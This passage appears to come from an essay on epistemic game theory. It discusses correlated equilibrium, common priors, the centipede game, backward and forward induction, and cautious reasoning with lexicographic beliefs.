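In these results, each player picks one option, and a mixed strategy represents the other players' uncertainty about which. This avoids a problem with the older reading, in which players really do randomise. Randomising makes sense for Holmes, who has to hide his plans from Moriarty, but Hi-Lo players want to be predictable. Yet Hi-Lo also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each player picks high with probability 1/3. Against such a player, high earns 2 × 1/3 and low earns the same, 1 × 2/3. It is hard to see why anyone would randomise to earn 2/3 on average when agreeing on low would earn 1. But it is easy to imagine two players who each think there is a 1/3 chance that the other will pick high.

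There are other ways to explain mixed equilibria without assuming that players randomise. Harsanyi showed in 1973 that almost all such equilibria can arise when players' payoffs vary slightly with moods that the others cannot see. One can also interpret the probabilities as the proportions of a large population that pick each option.

If a mixed strategy is only a belief, however, we cannot predict much from a mixed equilibrium. Two Hi-Lo players who give each other a 1/3 chance of picking high are indifferent between their options, so Ann may pick high while Bob picks low, and both get nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some theorists doubt for this reason that Nash equilibrium has much predictive power.

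### Correlated equilibrium

We can also ask what rationality and a common prior imply when the players don't know each other's conjectures. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, answered that the players will be in a correlated equilibrium, a concept he had introduced in 1974. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, illustrates it with the game of Hawk-Dove, in which two players each choose whether to press a claim or yield:

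| | Bob: yield | Bob: press |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: yield** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **Ann: press** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a mediator picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both yield, only Ann presses, or only Bob presses. The mediator tells each player only their own part. If the mediator tells Ann to press, she knows Bob will yield, so pressing earns her 5 and yielding would earn 4. If the mediator tells her to yield, Bob is equally likely to yield or press, and either choice earns her 2.5 on average, so she has no reason to disobey. Bob is in the same position. A correlated equilibrium is an assignment of probabilities to outcomes, like this one, in which no player can gain by disobeying if the others obey.

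Each player averages 10/3, or about 3.33. In the game's mixed Nash equilibrium, where each yields with probability 1/2, they average 2.5. The mediator improves on this by never letting both press.

Aumann's theorem does not require a mediator. Suppose the players share a common prior over everything that might happen, including their own choices, and every player is rational whatever happens. Then the probabilities that the prior gives to combinations of choices form a correlated equilibrium. The prior replaces the mediator's odds, and each player's private information replaces the mediator's instruction. Ann learns something about what Bob is likely to do from her own decision to yield, and because she is rational, yielding is a best reply to what she has learned.

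Halpern and Moses set out how the solutions are related. If rationality is common knowledge, the players choose rationalizable strategies. If they also have a common prior, their choices follow a correlated equilibrium. If that prior also makes their choices independent, the result is a Nash equilibrium. These equilibria give the probability of each outcome, so unlucky combinations remain possible. If Ann is equally likely to pick x or y, and Bob is independently equally likely to pick l or c, then x and c occur together a quarter of the time.

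In *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, Frahm (2016) rejects Aumann's conclusion because he thinks the choices of rational players can depend on one another.

### Why should the conjectures be correct?

Aumann and Brandenburger show what follows if players know each other's conjectures, but not how players could come to know them. They present their framework as a language for describing what players do and believe, and say they don't try to explain why. Critics since Tan and Werlang in 1988 have found the assumption of correct beliefs hard to reconcile with the idea that players choose without knowing what the others will do.

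Aumann and Brandenburger give one example of how a player could know another's conjecture. A woman buying a car knows that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and she knows what the statistics are. So she knows his conjecture about her. He may not know that she knows it, but their two-player result doesn't require that. They say they do not want to make too much of the story. It covers only half of what the result requires, since the salesman would also have to know her conjecture about him.

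In *Epistemological Bases for Nash and Rationalizability Theories of Prediction/Decision-Making in Games*, Hu and Kaneko (2026) revive a more general argument that the economist Leif Johansen proposed in 1982. Johansen assumed that each player takes the other to be rational in the same way as herself, can correctly predict any decision that is rational for the other, and maximises her payoff given her prediction. He argued that if the game has exactly one equilibrium, the players will choose it. This resembles the argument about a published book on rational play and has a similar limit. It only works if there is one rational decision to predict, so it can't help Ann choose between x and y.

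Experience is a more promising source of correct conjectures. Nash suggested in 1950 that equilibrium could arise in large populations whose members do no complicated reasoning but gather evidence about which strategies work best. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* describes models in which strategies that do better than average become more common. The population often reaches an equilibrium, but in games like rock-paper-scissors it can cycle endlessly, as the three kinds of male side-blotched lizard do: orange males beat blue ones, blue beat yellow, and yellow beat orange. For players who do reason, the essay cites a 1993 theorem by the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer that rational learners in a repeated game approach Nash play over time, provided, roughly, that their initial beliefs do not rule out what actually happens.

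A convention can also supply the conjectures. If everyone in a country drives on the right and everyone knows it, each driver correctly predicts the others. Aumann and Brandenburger cite a 1989 result by Brandenburger and Dekel that if two players' payoffs and conjectures are common knowledge, then their rationality is common knowledge if and only if the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. This may explain why people so easily confuse equilibrium with common knowledge of rationality, since the two coincide where a convention has already settled what everyone expects.

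Some tasks require more than correctly predicting what others will do. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025) built a logic that separates knowing another agent's strategy from knowing that others know it. They apply it to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. If Bob knows Ann's strategy, he can learn from her actions. But in the situation they study, Ann can act safely only if she knows that Bob will draw the right conclusion, so she has to know that he knows her strategy. They also show that in the binary consensus problem, where several agents have to agree on one of two values, the strategies must be common knowledge.

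### Where would a common prior come from?

Harsanyi held that rational people with the same information must assign the same probabilities, since nothing else could make them differ. If he was right, a common prior is part of rationality. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists allow people to have their own utilities but not their own probabilities, when Savage's theory derives both from each person's choices. People's trades also provide evidence against the assumption. If traders had a common prior and their rationality were common knowledge, nobody would buy a share merely because they disagreed with the seller about its value, since the seller's willingness to sell would be a warning. But people seem to make such trades all the time.

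The economist Faruk Gul asked what the prior represents. It could describe what the players believed at some earlier time, before they learned anything private. But there may have been no such time, and if there was, it is not obvious why they would all have believed the same thing. Otherwise, the prior is only a mathematical summary of the players' present beliefs, and it is unclear why it should be the same for everyone. Aumann replied in 1998 that the earlier stage can be hypothetical. He proved that players have a common prior if those with the same information always assign the same probabilities and everyone updates by Bayes' rule. Hédoin objects, with some justice, that this is circular, since it assumes that only differences in information can make probabilities differ.

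Hédoin also argues that the case for agreement on probabilities is weaker for other people's choices than for lotteries or the weather. Even if there were sound rules for assigning probabilities, Ann could not simply apply them to Bob's choice. His choice depends on his own probabilities, so the rules give her the right answer only if he follows them too, and she may be uncertain whether he does. The economist Herbert Gintis attributes common priors to a common culture instead. On this view, assuming common priors may be reasonable for people who know that they share a history, but the agreement is a fact about their community and not a part of rationality.

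Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, gives another argument for common priors. Suppose Ann is more optimistic than Bob, and she accepts that this is only because their temperaments differ, which has nothing to do with the facts. Then she has no reason to trust her own starting point more than his. Hanson concludes that people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors. This argument gives players a reason to adopt common priors, but it doesn't show that actual players have done so.

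Game theorists can still make predictions without a common prior. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes the frequent complaint that anything can happen without this assumption, and Aumann and Brandenburger's result for two players does not require a common prior.

### Does Hi-Lo have a rational answer?

In Hi-Lo, both players picking low meets every condition in Aumann and Brandenburger's result, even though most people would say that high is obviously the rational choice. If each player is certain that the other will pick low, both are rational to pick low, and all of this can be common knowledge. Picking high is rational for Ann only if she thinks there is at least a 1/3 chance that Bob will pick high. Whether she should think so depends on what he expects of her, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him. If she has no idea what he will do and gives even odds to each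 choice, high earns her 1 on average and low earns her 0.5, but the theory doesn't require even odds.

Hu and Kaneko treat this as a limit of what players can work out from the payoffs. They read Nash's theory as an account of how one player should think about another mind. Ann looks for a set of choices for herself and a set of predicted choices for Bob, where each choice in one set is a best reply to *every* choice in the other. Rationalizability requires only that each choice be a best reply to *some* prediction. Hu and Kaneko object that this lets a player pick whichever prediction suits her, which fails to respect the other player as an independent decision-maker.

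Hu and Kaneko illustrate the difference between rationalizability and their stricter test with a game in which each player has three strategies. If both pick their first strategy, they get 5 each. If only one does, both get −2. If neither does, they play a version of matching pennies for 1 or −1. Every strategy is rationalizable, because the matching-pennies strategies justify one another in a cycle, but only the first strategies pass the stricter test. In Hi-Lo, high with high and low with low each pass, but no set containing both does. Hu and Kaneko say that the players then need extra information, such as the fact that one equilibrium is better for both, or a history of play that makes one equilibrium stand out.

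Their charge against rationalizability is less convincing once players can assign probabilities to each other's choices. If Ann thinks l and c equally likely and picks x, she has taken both into account rather than arbitrarily settling on one. "Some" then reflects an outsider's ignorance of her conjecture and need not mean she was careless. The stricter test also requires more than rationality, since x can be rational for Ann even though it is not a best reply to c.

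Learning doesn't guarantee that players will pick high either. Suppose a large population plays Hi-Lo in random pairs and the more successful choice spreads. High earns more than low only if more than a third of the population already picks it. If fewer do, the population moves towards low and stays there. A convention of picking low can also last, because anyone who departs from it alone gets nothing.

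A different reply is team reasoning, developed by Sugden and the economist Michael Bacharach, among others, in which a player asks "What should *we* do?" and then does her part in the best answer. In Hi-Lo the best combination is high with high, so a team reasoner picks high. This explains why the answer seems obvious, but it departs from the usual assumption that each player looks for her own best reply to the others. It also raises the question of why Ann should expect Bob to reason as a member of the team. But if she thinks there is more than a 1/3 chance that he does, high is her best choice even by the ordinary calculation.

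Team reasoning does not help Ann and Bob in their original game. Their two good outcomes, x with l and y with c, each give both players 3, so the team has no single best combination to choose. They need a custom, a history of play or a chance to talk to coordinate on one.

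## Reasoning after a move that no rational player should make

Players who take turns can discover mid-game that they have misjudged each other. In the games so far, the players mostly chose without seeing each other's choices, so they could not. A game has *perfect information* if players move one at a time and everyone sees every move, as in chess. Samet (1993) remarked that these are the simplest games and yet a source of continuing debate. Much of the debate is about what a player should think when the other makes a move that looked irrational in advance.

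### Working back from the last move

The standard example is the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. Ann and Bob take turns, and each can stop the game or go on.

| | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at the first turn | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at the second turn | 1 | 4 |
| Ann stops at the third turn | 4 | 3 |
| Nobody stops | 3 | 6 |

Backward induction means solving such a game from the last move to the first:

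1. At the third turn, Ann gets 4 by stopping and 3 by going on, so she would stop.
2. At the second turn, Bob gets 4 by stopping. If he goes on, Ann will stop and he will get 3, so he would stop.
3. At the first turn, Ann gets 2 by stopping. If she goes on, Bob will stop and she will get 1, so she stops.

The players end up with 2 and 1, although both would do better if the game reached the third turn. Few people in experiments stop so early.

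The argument does not require common knowledge of rationality. Step 1 requires only that Ann is rational. Step 2 requires that Bob is rational and knows that Ann is. Step 3 requires that Ann is rational, knows that Bob is rational, and knows that he knows that she is. Each extra turn in a longer centipede adds one more level of knowledge.

### One level too many

If we add one more level, so that Bob also knows what Ann knows, he can follow her reasoning in step 3 and conclude that a rational Ann stops at once. Since he knows that she is rational, he knows that he will never have a turn. But step 2 was about what he does on his turn. If Ann goes on, at least one thing Bob was assumed to know is false, so he could not have known it.

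Common knowledge of rationality includes this extra level, so Bob cannot have it and also get a turn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the objection to Cristina Bicchieri and the economists Kaushik Basu and Philip Reny. The title of Bicchieri's (1989) paper, *Self-refuting theories of strategic interaction*, captures the worry that the theory's assumptions seem to undermine the reasoning that relies on them.

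If Bob merely believes these things, he can be surprised, and then he has to give up one of his beliefs. The game doesn't determine which one:

- He may decide that Ann is rational but misjudged him. Perhaps she thought he would go on. In that case she will still stop at the third turn, so he should stop now.
- He may decide that Ann is not rational, and that she might go on again. If he gives this a probability of p, going on earns him 3 + 3p on average, which is more than 4 if p is above 1/3.

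So Bob may have a good reason to go on. If Ann thinks the probability that he will go on is above 1/3, she should go on at her first turn, because she then expects more than the 2 she gets by stopping. Her choice therefore depends on how Bob would explain a move that, according to backward induction, she never makes. The economist Ken Binmore argued more generally in 1987 that rational players need not keep to their backward-induction strategies once someone has departed from them.

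The problem is more than a gap in the theory, because either explanation of Ann's move seems to undermine itself. If Bob takes her going on as proof that she is irrational, he may go on too, which makes going on a good move for a rational Ann and so no proof of irrationality. If he takes it as the move of a rational player, he stops, and a rational Ann who foresees this does not go on.

Basu turned this circle into a theorem in 1990. As Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, explain, he showed that no theory of rational play can meet four conditions that each look reasonable:

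1. Rational players choose whatever maximises their payoff at each turn.
2. Players start out certain that the others are rational, and stay certain until they see a move that no rational strategy includes.
3. After such a move, they can't rule out anything the irrational player might do.
4. If a strategy might earn a player at least as much as she might get by following the theory, the theory must allow that strategy too.

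Suppose the theory allows Ann only to stop. If she goes on, Bob must conclude that she is irrational and can't rule out that she will go on again, so he might go on himself. Ann might then get 4, so by the fourth condition the theory must allow her to go on. But if it does, Bob has no reason to think she is irrational. He stops, and she gets 1 when she could have had 2 by stopping.

One could reject the fourth condition, since a chance of a good result is a weak reason to call a strategy rational. Ann may be certain that Bob will stop, even though he might not. Reny's related result, as Dekel and Gul describe it, does not rely on that condition. The result is that, except in a rare class of games, rationality cannot be common certainty at every relevant point. In a centipede like this one, it cannot be common certainty at Bob's turn.

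Dekel and Gul attribute the problem to holding an assumption fixed while asking what happens when someone violates it. The backward-induction argument uses Bob's certainty that Ann is rational to show that he won't get a turn, and then assumes that he would be just as certain if he got one. Dekel and Gul add that theorists agree on the source of the problem but not on how to fix it.

### Aumann's theorem

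In *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge of Rationality*, Aumann (1994) proved that if rationality is common knowledge in a game of perfect information, the players reach the backward-induction outcome. The theorem applies to games in which, roughly, a player never has to choose between two moves that could lead to equally good outcomes for her.

In Aumann's model, each possible state specifies every player's full strategy. A player is irrational at a turn if he knows that another strategy would earn him more from that turn on. Aumann's condition of *substantive rationality* requires every player to be rational at all of his turns, including those that are never reached.

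In the centipede, this condition leads to the usual result. Ann must plan to stop at the third turn, since nothing Bob does afterwards can change her payoff. If Bob knows this, he must plan to stop at the second turn, since he knows that going on would earn him 3. Ann knows this, so she stops at the first. Common knowledge of rationality is consistent, and both players know that Bob will not have a turn. The theorem still requires his plan for that turn to be rational given what he knows in the actual state, in which Ann stops.

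This raises the question of what "if" means in the claim that Bob would stop if he had a turn. The material conditional, the simplest conditional in logic, is useless here because it is true whenever its first half is false. Dekel and Gul illustrate this with a puzzle from Bonanno. Suppose someone can choose $100 or nothing, and we assume she is rational. Since she does not choose nothing, the material conditional "if she chooses nothing, she gets $1,000" is true, which makes choosing the $100 look like a mistake.

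A counterfactual conditional would instead concern what Bob would do after Ann had surprised him, when he might have changed his mind about her. Aumann calls his conditionals "substantive" and claims they are neither material nor counterfactual. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a more modest reading, on which they describe what the players know about each turn before the game starts. On this reading, Aumann's theorem doesn't conflict with the objection from Bicchieri and Reny, because rationality can be common knowledge before the first move even though it could not be after a surprise.

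The theorem's conclusion also follows from weaker assumptions. In *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, Balkenborg and Winter worked in Aumann's framework and found that each player has to know that the players are rational at later turns, but not at earlier ones. This shows that the argument assumes Bob's view of Ann's next move does not depend on her last one.

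### Stalnaker's counterexample

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern, in *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, recalls a round table on the subject at a conference in 1998. Aumann stated his theorem, that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies the backward-induction solution. Stalnaker then stated the opposite theorem, that it does not. Halpern showed how both could be right, using a game with the same order of turns as the centipede but different payoffs:

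| | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at the first turn | 2 | 2 |
| Bob stops at the second turn | 1 | 1 |
| Ann stops at the third turn | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody stops | 3 | 3 |

Here the players' interests coincide, and by backward induction nobody stops. Halpern's model has five possible states, each of which fixes both players' plans:

| State | Ann, first turn | Bob, second turn | Ann, third turn |
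|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stop | stop | go on |
| 2 | go on | stop | go on |
| 3 | go on | stop | stop |
| 4 | go on | go on | go on |
| 5 | go on | go on | stop |

Ann always knows which state she is in. Bob can't tell state 2 from state 3, but he knows when he is in any other state. The actual state is 1, so Ann stops immediately and both players get a payoff of 2.

To say what would happen at turns that play doesn't reach, Halpern adds a rule that picks out, for each state and each turn, the closest state in which play does reach that turn. If play already reaches the turn, the state stays the same. Otherwise, the new state has to keep everyone's plans from that turn on. From state 1, the closest state in which Bob has a turn is state 2, and the closest in which Ann has a third turn is state 4. We can now check each choice in state 1:

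- At the third turn, the players would be in state 4. Ann would get 3 by going on and 0 by stopping, so her plan to go on is rational.
- At the second turn, the players would be in state 2, which Bob can't tell from state 3. If he went on, he would get 3 in state 2 but 0 in state 3, so he does not know that going on is better than the sure 1 from stopping. His plan to stop is not irrational. It would even maximise his expected payoff if he thought Ann less than 1/3 likely to go on.
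- At the first turn, Ann knows that Bob would stop and leave her with 1. She is rational to take 2.

Both players know that they are in state 1, so it is common knowledge that each would choose rationally at every turn. Yet each gets 2 instead of the 3 that backward induction predicts.

In state 1 Bob *knows* that Ann would go on at the third turn, but oddly, he would no longer know it if she surprised him by going on at the first. His doubt would be reasonable because he plans to stop, so her going on would look like a mistake that lowers her payoff by 1, and someone who makes one mistake may make another. The doubt in turn justifies his plan to stop.

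Bob's plan fails Aumann's test because, given what he knows in state 1, going on would earn him 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two definitions differ by a switch of quantifiers. For Aumann, there must be *one* state of knowledge, the players' actual one, given which the choice at *every* turn is rational. For Stalnaker, *every* turn must have *some* state of knowledge, the one the player would have on reaching it, given which the choice there is rational, so the state can change from turn to turn.

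Halpern also identified a condition that restores backward induction under Stalnaker's definition. After a surprise, a player must continue to rule out any plan for the rest of the game that he had ruled out before. Bob violates this condition in Halpern's model, because in state 1 he had ruled out that Ann would stop at the third turn, but he considers it possible after the surprise. Aumann's theorem is the special case in which surprises do not change beliefs about the rest of the game.

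Halpern's condition is a substantial assumption about how people change their minds, and it is hard to see why a rational player would have to satisfy it. Stalnaker seems right that rationality and common knowledge of rationality do not imply this assumption by themselves. In some games, though, the outcome follows without the assumption.

### Knowledge, belief and the original centipede

The original centipede is one of these games. Suppose the players have common knowledge of rationality and Ann nevertheless goes on. Then Bob has a turn, and since what he knows can't be false, he knows that she is rational and will stop at the third turn. So he stops. Ann knew that he would, so she knowingly gave up 2 for 1. A rational player wouldn't do that, so Ann stops at once. This argument covers only turns that play reaches, and it leaves open what Bob would do if he were surprised. The Stanford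 Encyclopedia cites work by Bonanno and by Aumann as examples of results that support the path of play but not the complete strategies.

The argument fails if the players merely have common belief in rationality, because beliefs can be false. Suppose Bob is certain at the start that Ann will stop at once. If she goes on instead, he will think it equally likely that she will stop or go on at the third turn, so he will go on, expecting 4.5. Ann is certain that he will do this, so she goes on at the first turn and stops at the third. She gets 4 and Bob gets 3.

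A player can make a wrong prediction without doubting anyone's rationality, as when Ann picked x and Bob picked c. Bob starts out certain that Ann is a rational player who stops because she expects him to stop. Ann is rational, but not the kind of rational player he expected.

Elchanan Ben-Porath worked out what common certainty of rationality at the beginning of a game implies in general. According to Dekel and Gul, the players can choose any strategies that survive one round of removing weakly dominated strategies, followed by repeated removal of strictly dominated ones. In the centipede game, the first round removes Ann's plan to go on at both her turns, because going on and then stopping is never worse and sometimes better. No other strategies are removed. Ann may stop at the first turn or the third, and Bob may stop or go on, so every outcome is possible except the one in which nobody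 stops.

Dekel and Gul consider common certainty at the start the most natural assumption for games with successive moves. It allows surprises, which common knowledge excludes by definition. But it lets us predict much less about what players will do, because it places few limits on what they may think after a surprise.

### Two rules for explaining a surprise

To predict more, a theorist has to add a rule about how players revise their beliefs. *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning* (Perea, 2010) compares two such rules.

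The first is *common belief in future rationality*. Whatever has happened, a player believes that the others will choose rationally from now on, that they believe the same of everyone else, and so on. The player draws no conclusions from past moves. The usual justification, which Dekel and Gul trace to the economist Reinhard Selten, is that a strange move was probably a slip and doesn't make another slip likely.

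The second is *common strong belief in rationality*, which Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi defined in 2002. A player who strongly believes something keeps believing it until the evidence contradicts it. After an unexpected move, she asks whether a rational opponent could have made it, and if so, she believes that her opponent is rational. She then asks whether a rational opponent who also strongly believes in *her* rationality could have made it, and if so, she believes that too. She continues like this and settles on the most sophisticated explanation that fits what she has seen. Reasoning from past moves to future ones in this way is called forward induction.

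The rules can recommend different acts. In an example of Perea's, with new labels here, Ann can take 3 and end the game, leaving Bob with 0. Otherwise they play the following game, choosing at the same time:

| | Bob: left | Bob: middle | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: top** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: bottom** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 4, 0 |

A rational Bob never picks right, so Ann can get at most 2 by playing the table game. If she expects Bob to be rational, she takes the 3. Suppose she turns it down.

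If Bob believes in future rationality, he treats this as a slip. He still believes that Ann is rational from here on and that she doesn't expect him to pick right. He therefore expects her to pick top, so he picks left.

If Bob strongly believes in Ann's rationality, he looks for a reason why she would give up 3. Top never pays more than 2, so she must be hoping for the 4 from bottom. Giving up 3 is rational if she thinks he is at least 2/3 likely to pick right, because bottom then pays at least 3 on average. He concludes that she will pick bottom, so he picks middle.

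Each rule attributes an error to Ann. Under the first she made a slip, and under the second she chose sensibly given a badly mistaken view of Bob. Nothing in the game shows which error is more likely. The second explanation is better if Ann is careful and hardly knows Bob, and the first is better if she has been pressing buttons in a hurry. Ann takes the 3 under both rules, so they differ only in what Bob would do if she didn't.

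Strong belief helps only when the surprising move has a rational explanation. If we raise the 3 to 5, every outcome of the table game is worse for Ann than taking the 5. If she turns it down anyway, Bob can no longer regard her as rational, so strong belief lets him pick either left or middle. Future rationality still leads him to left. Perea has another example in which strong belief narrows the players' choices more than future rationality does.

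One problem with future rationality is that its advice can depend on the order of moves even when nobody learns anything from the order. Suppose Ann has three options. The third pays her nothing whatever Bob does, while the others always pay her something. Bob has two options, and the second is a best reply only if he thinks Ann is at least 50% likely to pick her third. If they choose at the same time, he has to believe that she avoids her third option, so he picks his first. But if she chooses beforehand in secret, future rationality doesn't limit what he may believe about her choice, because it is in the past, so he may pick his second option. Under strong belief, he picks his first option in both cases.

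Strange moves are also harder to explain as slips when there are many of them. In a centipede game with a hundred turns, Bob could treat Ann's first failure to stop as a slip. After her twentieth, it would be odd for him to still expect her to stop at her next turn.

Strong belief also requires more of the players in other respects. They have to agree on which strategies are more rational than others, since each uses this ranking to explain the other's moves. In the table game, Bob's answer changes from middle to left if he removes irrational strategies in a different order, so both players must remove everything they can at each round. And when Ann turns down the 3, if Bob holds common strong belief in rationality, he has to suppose that she does not, since otherwise she would have known that he wouldn't pick right. Under future rationality, each player can go on believing that the other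 reasons in the same way.

In games of perfect information without ties, both rules always lead to the outcome that backward induction predicts. In the centipede, Bob stops under both rules. Under future rationality, he expects Ann to stop at the third turn whatever she did at the first. Under strong belief, he reasons that a rational Ann could have gone on if she expected him to go on, so he still regards her as rational and expects her to stop at the third turn. The lecture slides *Epistemic Game Theory*, by Eric Pacuit and Olivier Roy, describe strong belief as the dominant account of the conditions for backward induction.

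### What Ann could gain by seeming irrational

Under either rule, Ann can't profit by going on in the centipede. If Bob took her going on as a sign that she might do so again, he would go on too, and she could stop at the third turn for 4, twice what she gets by stopping at once. In Halpern's game, by contrast, she and Bob both want to reach the end, but she settles for 2 because going on would make her look unreliable.

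Suppose it is common knowledge that there is a 20% chance that Ann is a stubborn type who never stops, and that she and Bob are otherwise rational. If a rational Ann always went on at the first turn, Bob would learn nothing from it. He would still think there was only a 20% chance that she was stubborn, which is less than the 1/3 he needs to go on, so he would stop. In equilibrium, a rational Ann goes on half the time. The overall probability that Ann goes on is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the stubborn type accounts for a third of that. This makes Bob indifferent between stopping and going on, and he goes on a third of the time. A rational Ann who goes on gets 4 a third of the time and 1 otherwise, which averages 2, the same as she would get by stopping. With so short a game and so small a doubt, she gains nothing by imitating the stubborn type.

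A longer game changes this. With two more turns, Bob can stop at the fourth for payoffs of 3 to Ann and 6 to Bob, and Ann can stop at the fifth for 6 and 5. If nobody stops, they get 5 and 8. With the same 20% chance of a stubborn Ann, there is an equilibrium in which a rational Ann always goes on at the first turn and Bob always goes on at the second. At the third turn, she stops half the time and gets 4. When she goes on, Bob goes on a third of the time, as before, and she averages 4. So she gets 4 on average, compared with 2 if she stops at once.

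Bob gains too. At the second turn he can get 4 by stopping. If he goes on, Ann stops with probability 0.4 and he gets 3. Otherwise he reaches the fourth turn, where he can get 6. Going on gives him 4.8 on average, compared with the 1 he gets if Ann stops on the first turn. He knows exactly how often a rational Ann imitates a stubborn one, so she isn't fooling him.

In the three-turn game, Ann can gain in this way only if the chance that she is stubborn is above 1/3. This threshold falls to 1/9 with five turns and, if the payoffs keep growing in the same pattern, is divided by three again with each further pair of turns. So in a long centipede game, a rational player may continue for many turns without expecting the other to make a mistake, as long as it is common knowledge that there is a small chance that she is not rational.

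## Caution about choices that rational players rule out

Bob had trouble in the centipede because he was certain of what Ann would do and then saw her do something else. A cautious player avoids such certainty by giving every choice open to the others some probability, however small. So a cautious player never picks a weakly dominated strategy, which can be a best reply only to conjectures that rule something out. Conversely, a strategy that no other strategy or mixture of strategies weakly dominates is a best reply to some conjecture that gives every choice a positive probability. Game theorists call the rule against weakly dominated strategies *admissibility*, and Samuelson (1991), in *Dominated Strategies and Common Knowledge*, counts it among the basic tenets of their field.

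Caution is hard to combine with confidence in other people's rationality, even in a very small game:

| | Bob: L | Bob: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: T** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Ann: B** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

T always pays Ann 1, while B pays her 1 or 0, so T weakly dominates B. If the players know that Ann is cautious and that both are rational, they can reason like this:

1. Ann gives R some probability, so she picks T.
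2. Bob knows this and is certain of T, so he picks L, which pays him 1 where R pays 0.
3. Ann can work this out, so she is certain of L.
4. T and B now both pay her 1, because R was her only reason to avoid B.

Step 3 contradicts step 1, since a cautious Ann cannot be certain of L. The usual method of repeatedly removing weakly dominated strategies hides this conflict. It removes B, then R, leaving T and L. But B did worse than T only against R, so once R is gone, Ann has no reason to reject B. With strict dominance, later removals never undo the reason for an earlier one.

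### Samuelson's contradiction

We could ask for less caution, so that Ann has to allow only for choices that a rational Bob might make. Samuelson's model works in this way. Each player considers the options that remain open to the other, and rejects one of her own options if and only if another weakly dominates it against those. He asked which options could remain open if all this were common knowledge. In Ann and Bob's game, every answer fails:

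- If only L is open to Bob, Ann has no reason to reject B. Both T and B are then open to her, so Bob has no reason to reject R, which pays him more against B.
- If only R is open to Bob, Ann picks T, and Bob should pick L.
- If both L and R are open to Bob, Ann picks T, and Bob should reject R.

Samuelson proved that the contradiction remains even if the players are unsure which options are open to each other. But the contradiction depends on the "only if" in his rule. If players merely had to avoid dominated options, T for Ann and L for Bob would be consistent. Ann would then be avoiding B for some reason other than caution, though, and Samuelson wanted to know what caution alone implies. His rule also fits the idea that people break ties privately. If T and B are equally good for Ann, Bob can't work out from the game which she will pick.

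Cubitt and Sugden (2014), in *Common reasoning in games*, study a version with probabilities, in which players maximise expected utility and treat the others' choices as independent. The players give some probability to everything a rational opponent might choose, and none to anything else. Ann and Bob's game then has a solution, in which Bob picks L and Ann may pick either T or B. But Bob must think B is less than 50% likely, because otherwise R would be at least as good for him as L. So the assumptions seem to prove that Ann usually breaks a tie in favour of T, although nothing in her payoffs suggests that she would. Cubitt and Sugden found the same oddity in another game and named it the Proving Too Much Paradox.

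### Two drivers and three hotel guests

Some British roads used to have three lanes, with the middle one for overtaking in both directions. In Cubitt and Sugden's example, two drivers approach each other, and each can stay in lane or pull out. If both pull out, each gets 0. Otherwise, each gets 1.

Although pulling out is weakly dominated, we cannot rule it out for both drivers. If each were certain that the other would stay in lane, each could pull out without doing worse, so neither should be certain. In the only solutions, one driver stays in lane and the other may either stay or pull out. The game is symmetrical, so the drivers cannot work out by reasoning which of them has which role.

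Elimination leads to the same asymmetry if we remove one strategy at a time. If we first remove the first driver's option of pulling out, the second driver no longer risks anything by pulling out and so keeps both options. If we start with the second driver, the roles are reversed. Removing both drivers' options of pulling out at once leaves both in lane, which is why theorists usually remove all weakly dominated strategies together in each round.

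With three players there may be no solution. Tom, Dick and Harry are staying at an isolated hotel, where each can eat in the restaurant or in his room. Tom wants to avoid Dick, Dick wants to avoid Harry, and Harry wants to avoid Tom. Each is otherwise indifferent about where he eats. Suppose Tom might go to the restaurant. Harry then stays in his room, so Dick can safely go to the restaurant, and Tom should therefore stay in his room, which contradicts the assumption. Now suppose Tom will certainly stay in his room. Harry may then go to the restaurant, so Dick stays in his room, and Tom may therefore go to the restaurant, which is again a contradiction.

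Every two-player game has at least one solution under Cubitt and Sugden's definition. They report that Börgers and Samuelson (1992), who use a slightly different definition in *"Cautious" Utility Maximization and Iterated Weak Dominance*, found a two-player game with no solution under that definition.

### Ranked beliefs

Ann's problem is that she has to take R into account and also dismiss it. She can do both if her beliefs take a form that Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, introduced. A player with ranked beliefs has a first hypothesis about the others, a second hypothesis, and so on, each with its own probabilities. She compares her strategies under the first hypothesis and consults the next one only to break a tie. (The word *lexicographic* refers to dictionaries, which order words by their first letters and use the second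 letters only to break ties.)

Suppose Ann's first hypothesis is that Bob picks L, and her second is that he picks R. T and B are equally good for her under the first hypothesis, but T is better under the second. So she picks T, even though she considers R infinitely less likely than L. If Bob's first hypothesis is that Ann picks T, he picks L, and neither player has to undo an earlier step in their reasoning.

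In *Admissibility in Games*, Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008) build a theory of rational play on such beliefs. A player in their theory is rational only if she is cautious, meaning that her ranking leaves nothing out. Ann *assumes* that Bob is rational if she considers every rational version of him infinitely more likely than every irrational one. Assumption in this sense is closely related to strong belief in games with successive moves, since under both, a player prefers rational explanations for as long as she can.

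What follows depends on which versions of each other the players take into account. A game with the same structure as one of Brandenburger and colleagues' examples shows why:

| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: up** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
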